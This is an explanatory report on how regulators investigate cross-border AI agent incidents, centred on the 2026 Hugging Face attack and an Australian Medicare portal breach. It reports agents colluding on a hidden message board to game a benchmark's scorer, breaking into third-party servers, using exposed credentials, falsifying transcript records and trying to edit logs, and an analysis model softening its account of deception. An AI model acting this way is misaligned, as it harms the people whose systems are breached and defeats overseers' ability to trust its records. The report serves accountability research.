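# Supervisory colleges and joint investigation of cross-border AI agent incidents

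## What makes a cross-border AI agent incident hard to investigate

A cross-border AI agent incident is one in which an AI system acting by itself causes harm, and its maker, its user, the computers it ran on and the people it harmed are not all in the same country. These incidents are hard to investigate because the evidence is in more than one country, while regulators and police get their powers from national law, and those powers mostly end at the border. Several such incidents came to light in 2026, including a breach of an Australian government portal by an American company's agent.

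An invented case shows the difficulty. A company in country A trains an AI model and sells access to it. A freight firm in country B uses an agent built on that model to trace late deliveries, and the agent runs on rented servers in country C. One Friday night, while looking for a missing container, the agent finds a password that a warehouse operator in country D has left exposed on a web page. It logs in and, while searching, overwrites three weeks of the warehouse's customs records. Nobody at the freight firm told it to do either. On Monday the warehouse staff find the damage and call the police, who see only a login from an unfamiliar address.

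An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. It uses what it finds to plan and carry out a task of several steps with limited supervision, so a system that only looks things up does not qualify, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four British regulators coordinate their work. The company in A is the developer, which trains the model behind the agent. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, calls such a company the provider. The freight firm is the deployer, which uses the agent. Real cases can involve more parties, since one company may train the model, another build the agent around it and a third use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing gaps between what each of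 these parties knows.

Agent records are the written reasoning, messages, tool calls and server logs stored as evidence of what an agent did. For a simpler AI system, an investigator might need only a single input and the output that followed. An agent incident unfolds over many reasoning steps, tool uses and memory reads, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the record has to cover the whole path. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full log includes the instructions the model received, the web pages and other outside material it read, its reasoning, its actions, and the logs of the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.

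In the freight case every step of the agent passes through the developer's model, so the developer probably has the fullest copy of the reasoning, and the freight firm has part of the rest. The warehouse has its own server logs, which show a login and a string of overwritten files and nothing about why. (With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer might hold no records at all and the deployer would hold nearly everything.)

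### Applying a law abroad and enforcing it abroad

International law separates a state's power to apply its law to conduct (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its power to enforce that law (jurisdiction to enforce). ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for judges, describes jurisdiction to enforce as a country's "ability to induce or compel compliance or to punish noncompliance".

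A state may regulate conduct abroad that affects its territory or is deliberately directed at it, provided the state and the conduct are genuinely connected, as Shurson (2025) explains in *Investigative Jurisdiction*. Country D can therefore very probably apply its computer-misuse law to what happened in the warehouse's systems, because the damage occurred in D. Its claim would be weaker under a test of whether the foreign company targeted D, since neither the developer nor the freight firm did. Legislatures already use this power to regulate conduct abroad. For example, the EU AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and systems whose output is used in the EU, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

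A state's power to enforce its laws traditionally stops at its border. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. This plainly bars D from sending police into the developer's offices in A, but it is less clear whether it bars D from emailing the developer to demand the logs. Shurson sides with the dominant view that such a demand is also enforcement because it is backed by the threat of a penalty, though some lawyers say that nothing happens abroad until the state tries to impose the penalty.

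States have already acted while this legal question remains unsettled. Belgian courts, for instance, have ordered an American service provider to hand over data or pay a penalty. Shurson would accept a limited power to issue such orders in criminal cases, on four conditions. The investigating state must have jurisdiction over both the crime and the company that receives the order, the order must concern only digital evidence, and it must not violate another state's sovereignty or the rights of the person whose data are at stake. In the freight case, the outcome would depend mostly on whether D has jurisdiction over the developer. If the developer sells its services in D, D has a fair argument for ordering it to produce the logs. Otherwise, D's law would apply, but D would have hardly any means of getting the documents.

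Britain has been in roughly that position with 4chan, an American message board. The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services with British users wherever the operator is. In April 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sent 4chan a formal notice asking for its assessment of the risk from illegal content. It later sent a second notice asking about 4chan's worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that 4chan complied with neither. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for this failure in October 2025, plus daily penalties, and another £520,000 in March 2026 for breaching other duties under the Act.

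4chan and Kiwi Farms had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington to block the UK's Online Safety Act. Curcio (2026) reported in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that a federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because American law gives foreign government bodies immunity from most lawsuits. The ruling left Ofcom free to keep applying British law but gave it no way to collect fines. Both forums operate from the United States and have no physical presence in Britain, so Ofcom would most likely have to go to an American court to collect, and American courts need not enforce foreign penalties.

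The home authority is the regulator of the country where the company under investigation is based. A host authority is the regulator of another country where the company operates or where the harm occurred. A's regulator is the home authority for the developer and B's is the home authority for the freight firm, so one incident can have two home authorities. D's regulator is a host authority for both companies. A country may also have more than one regulator with an interest. The DRCF paper gives the example of a single retail agent that could raise questions for British data protection, financial, communications and competition regulators.

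### Six steps, four countries

An investigation begins when an authority learns that something has happened and that an agent was involved. In the freight case, the damage is in D, but the logs that link it to an agent are elsewhere. The developer or the freight firm may know first and not want to tell anyone, which is the usual argument for mandatory incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI describes the purpose of such reporting as closing the gap between what AI companies know and what governments know. However, the EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on harm having occurred, as Pustozerova and colleagues observe, so an agent that breaks into a system without damaging anything can fall outside it. A report to A's regulator also helps D only if A passes it on.

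Someone then has to preserve the records quickly. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Part of what steered the agent, such as a web page with hidden instructions, may exist only while the agent is running. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may also end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up slowly. The rule is also one of the requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. An order to preserve the developer's records has the most force in A, the freight firm's in B and the hosting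 company's in C. Authorities in D have the most reason to seek one, but they can freeze only the warehouse's own logs.

Access follows the same lines. The United States is country A for the best-known developers, and its authorities have used their powers to demand records. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, had demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). These powers matter because a voluntary request failed even within the United States. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI in August asking for the logs of its cybersecurity incidents. The company replied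 on 31 August without providing them, and Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient".

Country C could in principle order the hosting company to copy the data on its servers, but it has little reason to, since nobody there did anything wrong or was harmed, and the location of data is often accidental. Shurson imagines an American email company with an Irish subsidiary, servers in Iceland and copies in Britain, with some messages still in transit when the police order arrives. D's formal route to records in A or C is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. It is slow, and a regulator investigating a breach of safety rules may have no crime to cite in the request.

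Even if D gets the logs, it may need the developer's help to analyse them. To test an explanation, investigators may have to run the incident again with the same model version and settings, and in severe cases to look inside the model itself, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for them. The logs also need careful reading, because an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that led to its action. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may tamper with its own logs, that the clocks on different machines may disagree, and that harm can come from how components interact even when each one works as designed. Few regulators have people who can do this work, and for most incidents the best qualified people work for the developer.

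Findings are easier to reach, since any of the four countries can make them under its own law, but their usefulness depends on the evidence. Ofcom could find 4chan in breach without seeing any documents because failing to answer itself breached the Act. A similar finding against the developer would not explain why the agent used the password. The companies' explanations are hard to check from outside. Anthropic assured Congress that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented three incidents in its tests, and Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs.

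D can fine the developer, but whether it can collect depends on where the developer keeps its assets. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director, Griffiths (2026), reported that by October 2026 the regulator had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, and that two providers had paid a total of £135,000. The fined providers were mostly small services based overseas. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom can seize, which should also be true of the big AI developers. A host country can also close its market to the developer. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers cut off a service, though not merely for an unpaid fine. Only the developer can fix the model, and A's authorities are best placed to make it do so. In the meantime,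 B's authorities can stop the freight firm from using the agent.

### Three degrees of cooperation

No single country in the freight case can complete all six steps alone. Privacy regulators have dealt with this problem for longer than AI regulators have, and they already classify cooperation by how closely the authorities work together. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global CAPE* (2023), an arrangement for cooperation between privacy authorities, provides for information sharing and for parallel or joint investigations. The Global Privacy Assembly's *An Enforcement Cooperation Handbook* (2021), which the Canadian and British privacy regulators prepared, has a finer scale that runs from sharing non-confidential experience, through coordinated action and sharing confidential material, to collaborative investigations. Three degrees of cooperation are enough for agent incidents.

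The loosest form of cooperation is sharing information. A's regulator tells D's regulator that an agent caused the damage and, if its law lets it share confidential material, perhaps sends some of the logs. Authorities often sign a memorandum in advance for this purpose, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Dutch data protection authority did.

In coordinated parallel investigations, each authority makes its own requests and reaches its own findings, but the authorities agree on timing and on who asks for what. The developer still answers several sets of questions, and the authorities may still reach different accounts of the same incident, though coordination makes unintended differences less likely.

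In a joint investigation, several authorities run one inquiry with a shared plan and shared evidence. The Global Privacy Assembly handbook claims this is more efficient than duplicate proceedings and lets each authority draw on the others' strengths. In the freight case, A would contribute its power over the developer, B its power over the freight firm, and D the warehouse's logs and the victim's account. D's officials would still have no power in A. They would depend on A's regulator being willing to use its own powers and free to share the results with them. Regulators can set up a joint investigation for a single event, or it can grow out of a standing group such as the supervisory colleges that oversee international banks.

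## The Hugging Face attack: many separate investigations and one outside review

In the invented freight case, four countries each held part of the evidence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face should have been easier to investigate, because OpenAI had trained the models, run the agents and kept most of the records. Several American authorities have since asked the company for records. But as far as is publicly known, the only outsiders who have read the agents' transcripts in bulk are three researchers OpenAI invited, on terms it set.

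### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack on it grew out of a test inside OpenAI's systems using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

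OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for one another through an internal system, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Much of this material was about ways to cheat on the test. The agents also broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal Labs, a cloud company, and used it to reach the internet more freely. They did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure. On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers. About 700 took part in the attack, and they reached private database records and code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

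Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. It announced on 16 July that an outside party had broken in, according to a 10 August letter from the Office of Representative Casar. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, according to a letter from the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal (2026). OpenAI discovered the cause at least a week after the first misbehaviour, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

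Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, based on the agents' written reasoning. For about 60%, the main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, although early reports had said the agents were after the test's solutions. For roughly 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and most of the agents expressed both motives. Still, Hugging Face could hardly have distinguished the two motives using only data from its own servers, just as the warehouse in the freight case could see the damage but not the reason for it.

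### Three investigators, six days

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, joined them under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and expected to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI asked them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in all. They took no payment but used free model access from OpenAI that they value at about $400,000. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. The outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune (2026).

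The extra visits helped the investigators learn how much evidence they were missing. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. They still did not know how complete the transcripts were, so on the second visit they drew 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace three of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

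OpenAI then ran a simple search for the agents that had used the board and handed over about 1,200 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and linked six more to an agent in the set. If the review had ended after the planned two days, they would have described the attack after seeing less than a third of it. Any outsider can use their test to check a company's disclosure with little effort, but it requires two sets of records that refer to the same events, so a regulator who received only transcripts could not have run it.

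Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased research model had powered nearly all the others.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes caught late. It once missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another time reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summaries also tended to describe the agents' behavior too favorably. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second instance of Sol, assigned to review the episode, suggested that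 the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies, but they are not confident that they would have detected one. They also think the work would not have been feasible in the time available without AI.

### The terms of the review

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope left out the similar message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions on matters such as the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the one on whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part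 of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security compromise extended and how well OpenAI had investigated.

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company had over a hundred verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to thirty in the published version, so it paraphrases many of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

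Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that the reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In a letter, Senator Blumenthal accused OpenAI of dictating the terms and allowing data from only a single week (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*). The formal period was 18 days, but he was nearly right about the data. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the case to an air crash and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the investigation in this way. Fortune (2026) reported the comparison and called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to turn over evidence. Other critics rejected the word "independent" altogether because the reviewers relied on OpenAI's goodwill for data, computing and any future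 invitation.

The investigators concede part of this. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew while drafting that their report might make developers less willing to bring in outsiders after the next serious incident. This affected some of their judgement calls about editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. That influence seems to damage the review's independence more than any single redaction, because readers cannot tell which passages it affected. The investigators also describe OpenAI as forthcoming. While its own inquiry was still running, OpenAI let them see more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and speak with nine of its researchers in some depth. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

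METR had already proposed a standard for investigating such incidents. As The Decoder describes it, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigation of the worst ones or at least review it in depth. They would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the outside researchers got nearly complete transcripts and some interviews. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers, and questions about training were out of scope.

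The critics are therefore right about the scope, but their criticism of access is weaker, because access within that scope was much fuller by the third visit than at the start. The review is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote over about a week, but it cannot show whether OpenAI was negligent, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

### Falsified and missing records

An investigator who obtains a full log still has to check that it is accurate. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some of their tool calls, the commands that an agent sends to a computer. A transcript might show one command when the agent had run another, or an output that the command never produced. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot. Subtler falsification would be harder to find, and Sol's search missed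 several known cases, so 96 is a minimum. At least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering was aimed at the test's automated scorer, not at people. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had set up no such check. A regulator would face the same false record whatever the agents' motive. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that the falsification had succeeded, as an earlier search for deception had missed it. Agents also tried to edit or delete past entries, but the investigators found no case in which this had worked by 13 July.

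Other evidence disappeared without any attempt to hide it. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in the internal system they were using to communicate, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased every message on an earlier board. Resets of the agents' computing environments lost the records of perhaps another 3–4% of the activity. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to rebuild the timeline, mostly from moments when an agent saw the current time.

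OpenAI copied the main board on 20 July. It says that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights over the machines that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they cannot rule it out.

An order to preserve evidence would therefore have to arrive within days and cover the logs, the systems that the agents could alter, and a working copy of the model. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. Investigators can also compare the developer's records with records that the agents never controlled. If an agent attacks Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face may have a trace of the attack even if the transcript doesn't show it, so investigators have a reason to collect the victim's logs even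 when the developer cooperates fully. In a cross-border case, those logs will often be in another country.

Models' reasoning may not stay readable either. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September, as "less monitorable". He added that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face review, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make the same kind of investigation harder.

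### The American inquiries

OpenAI is an American company, so every American regulator with power over it is a home authority. Members of Congress were the first to write to the company. On 31 July Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Among other things, he raised the security of testing environments and the problem that a model's guardrails can stop defenders from using it for forensic work. The METR and Redwood team had just run into this problem, and could do its analysis only because OpenAI gave it a version of Sol without the usual cybersecurity filters.

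Representative Greg Casar and other House members sent their letter on 10 August, asking for the logs and about any negligence by OpenAI. The company did not provide the logs. According to a follow-up letter from Casar, its reply pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and the METR and Redwood review. That review, which OpenAI cited in response to a question about negligence, had not been allowed to consider the company's safeguards.

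State attorneys general have stronger tools. A group of them demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying any, but the demand itself does not give the attorneys general any documents. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, which a court can enforce. A state that subpoenas a company based elsewhere may still have to show that its courts have power over that company, so US states face a smaller version of the problem that countries face.

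On 9 September two senators wrote separately to Altman. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with 16 questions and a broad request for documents, due on 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected that the company had redacted important details from its report. Blumenthal wanted answers by 24 September. He asked for a list of all incidents in which agents had escaped containment, and asked whether OpenAI had refused any request from METR or Redwood.

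The review had already partly answered that last question. On 3 August the investigators proposed that OpenAI give them a broader set of data. OpenAI said the full set would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing one. About two weeks later, it supplied most of what they had wanted.

ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) described the senators' letters as separate queries. Hawley and Blumenthal did not send joint questions, although they had jointly introduced a bill on AI risk the year before. Neither letter was a subpoena. A congressional committee can issue one, but a letter from its chairman is a request, even if it sets a firm deadline. OpenAI did not respond to Axios, but a spokesperson told Kapko that the incident was an important moment for AI safety, and that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report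 on what happened and how it was strengthening its security.

The inquiries became more formal in the autumn, when the Federal Trade Commission demanded records and California's attorney general issued a subpoena. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The lawsuit gives the state access to discovery, in which each side can require the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath, and a judge settles disputes. It probably has the best chance of any American inquiry of getting the complete records, including those from before and after the period that METR and Redwood examined. But the case may take years, and the court can keep the evidence confidential.

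### No sign of shared evidence

There is no public record of any of these authorities sharing evidence with each other or with a regulator abroad. Some attorneys general coordinated the joint preservation demand, but that does not show that they share the material they receive. Subpoenaed material is often confidential, so some sharing may have happened without becoming public.

Foreign authorities had reasons to want the evidence. The EU sent OpenAI information requests, and another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal in June. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers thought OpenAI had known about the site by June. The German records would bear on how long the company had known that its agents were communicating this way, which matters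 to California's suit as much as to a European regulator.

Separate inquiries also multiply the cost of analyzing the evidence. Each authority that obtains the transcripts will have to repeat some version of the analysis for which Wijk and colleagues used $400,000 of computing. OpenAI also had to raise the researchers' rate limit on its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute to make the work practical. A state attorney general would need the same help from the company under investigation, or would have to send the transcripts to a rival's model.

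## The Medicare portal breach: an Australian victim and an American developer

When OpenAI reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack, it found other victims, including the Australian government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. No Australian agency seems to have noticed until OpenAI emailed in September. As in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both developer and deployer and held nearly all the agent records, while Australia's agencies were host authorities and had only the server.

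### What the agent did

OpenAI trains its models on research questions of the kind users ask, and one task that month required the agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it explained that the model was supposed to use published figures and had difficulty finding them. Gibson (2026) reproduced much of that statement in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

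Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. There it ran commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read source code, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

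OpenAI says the agent did not reach any patient's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that the portal held non-sensitive statistics, that there was no evidence of harm to any individual, and that nothing so far pointed to a wider compromise of Services Australia's network (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, transcript, 2026). As of early October, nobody independent had confirmed these statements.

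OpenAI has also changed its account of whether the model accessed credentials. On 10 September it told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence of this. In its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An intruder can use stolen credentials to get into other systems, so for 18 days Services Australia had less reason than it should have had to replace them.

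The same statement named three other bodies whose sites OpenAI's models had accessed. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), a public crime map at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau had login details built into it, and a model used them to obtain configuration data and logs. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and downloaded survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear whether that material should have been accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they did download appears to have been public. OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September, the crime bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September. It explained that the institute's case had not met its thresholds for disclosure, but did not say what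 those thresholds were. By 10 October it had given notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### Ninety-seven days

Albanese and most of the press dated the breach to 18 June, while the timeline from the tabled documents gives 19 June. Both are correct, because the agent entered the portal between about 4am and 5am on Friday 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. Similarly, OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September in Australia, when it was 9 September in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the notice, but it measures from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notice. The gap was 83 days on either calendar.

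In Australian time, the public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened.

| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1 | Both |
| First reading to confirmation | 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia |
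| Confirmation to prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 | Australian government |
| Prime minister's office to public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 | Australian government |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of delay, but for up to 54 of them it apparently did not know what its agent had done. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and may have found it somewhat earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has put the cost of such a review at more than $500,000 a day. Better monitoring in June would have shortened this stage, but a legal duty to report would not have, because OpenAI could not have reported a breach it had not yet found.

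OpenAI knew about the breach but did not tell Australia for the next 29 days. The company says it wanted to finish investigating and then give each agency a detailed account. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could have exploited it, and the agency that could fix it did not know about it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

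OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than the one it chose. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and, according to the Guardian, said that Altman did not mention the incident. The email went to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and it described a "security vulnerability". That address was a poor choice for OpenAI, whose own agent had used a flaw to get in.

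The government accounted for most of the other 14 days. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the email at 2.12pm on 11 September, about 35 and a half hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the cybersecurity team began to test whether the flaw was real, and its head warned other executives of "a potential vulnerability". On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw, and Services Australia told the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The responsible minister heard at the end of that week. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

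Some of this time was reasonable. An agency should not announce a breach on the strength of one email, and Albanese said the last few days were spent establishing the facts. The four days between confirmation and word reaching the national cyber coordinator are harder to excuse. Only OpenAI could explain what the agent had been doing, but according to the Guardian, Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered a briefing. That delay, which is not in the table, is also harder to excuse.

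OpenAI accounts for 29 of the days of delay after somebody knew about the breach, and Australia for 14. This makes the developer responsible for about two-thirds of the avoidable delay, and for much more if its failure to notice the breach in June also counts. A perfect reporting rule for developers would not have prevented the Australian delay. The emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to, so the company had some control over the timing even after it had reported the breach.

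### How serious it was

Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and said he had expressed Australia's extreme concern to Altman. He objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. He also said the agent met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October but called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

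The two men hardly disagree about the damage, which was small on the known facts. They differ because one was judging the value of the data and the other the agent's conduct. The loss of a set of spending statistics and some internal files is minor. But OpenAI had asked for a published number, and its agent ran commands on a foreign government's server to get it, without anyone telling it to. The simplicity of the method is not much comfort, since an agent that will use a simple method will presumably use a harder one when it can.

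Some experts doubted that it was a break-in. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, found from archived copies of the portal that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access. The site's own code sent statistics queries to an address that required no login, so the agent may have been using the site partly as it was designed to be used. The files it wrote may have been chart images, which the portal creates whenever anyone requests a chart. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the British government's cyber security centre, told the outlet that nobody could yet be sure the event counted as a hack. Bot Mutiny, which summarised this analysis, notes that it predates OpenAI's public statement. Running commands and retrieving credentials go well beyond a guest's query, so the innocent explanation now looks weaker, though the main evidence against it is OpenAI's own account.

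### What Australia could do

Australian law could apply because the server was Australian, but it is less clear whether anyone broke it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia "would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But the usual Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of the access in June. The guest access that The Record found would also matter, because a prosecutor would have to show that the data were restricted. Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether any offence had occurred and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. As of early October, no authority had announced a finding that the access was unlawful.

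He also set up a taskforce under his department, with the Signals Directorate, the cyber coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, the government's Office of AI and Services Australia. Its job is to review the incident, decide whether existing procedures suit incidents that AI causes, and consider law enforcement and legislation. The Department of Home Affairs ordered agencies to take stock of their old systems. These steps deal with the Australian side of the problem, and the government could take them without OpenAI's help.

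Albanese referred the breach to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which in practice could not compel an executive to travel from the United States. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". The committee could not check either company's records itself.

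Australia has some economic leverage over OpenAI, while Ofcom had none over 4chan. OpenAI is partnering with the Australian company NextDC on a large data centre in Sydney, which in late September still needed approval from the state of New South Wales. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the incident could count against such applications. A company that wants to build in a country has a reason to answer the government's questions even when no court can make it do so. But Australian technology laws have already angered the Trump administration, and a harder line on American AI companies could add to the strain.

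The government plans AI legislation for 2027 that may require AI companies to report security breaches their products cause. Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but that rule applies to the organisation that suffers the intrusion. In this case the victim did not know about it, and the company that did had no comparable duty. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August, Services Australia would have learned of the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

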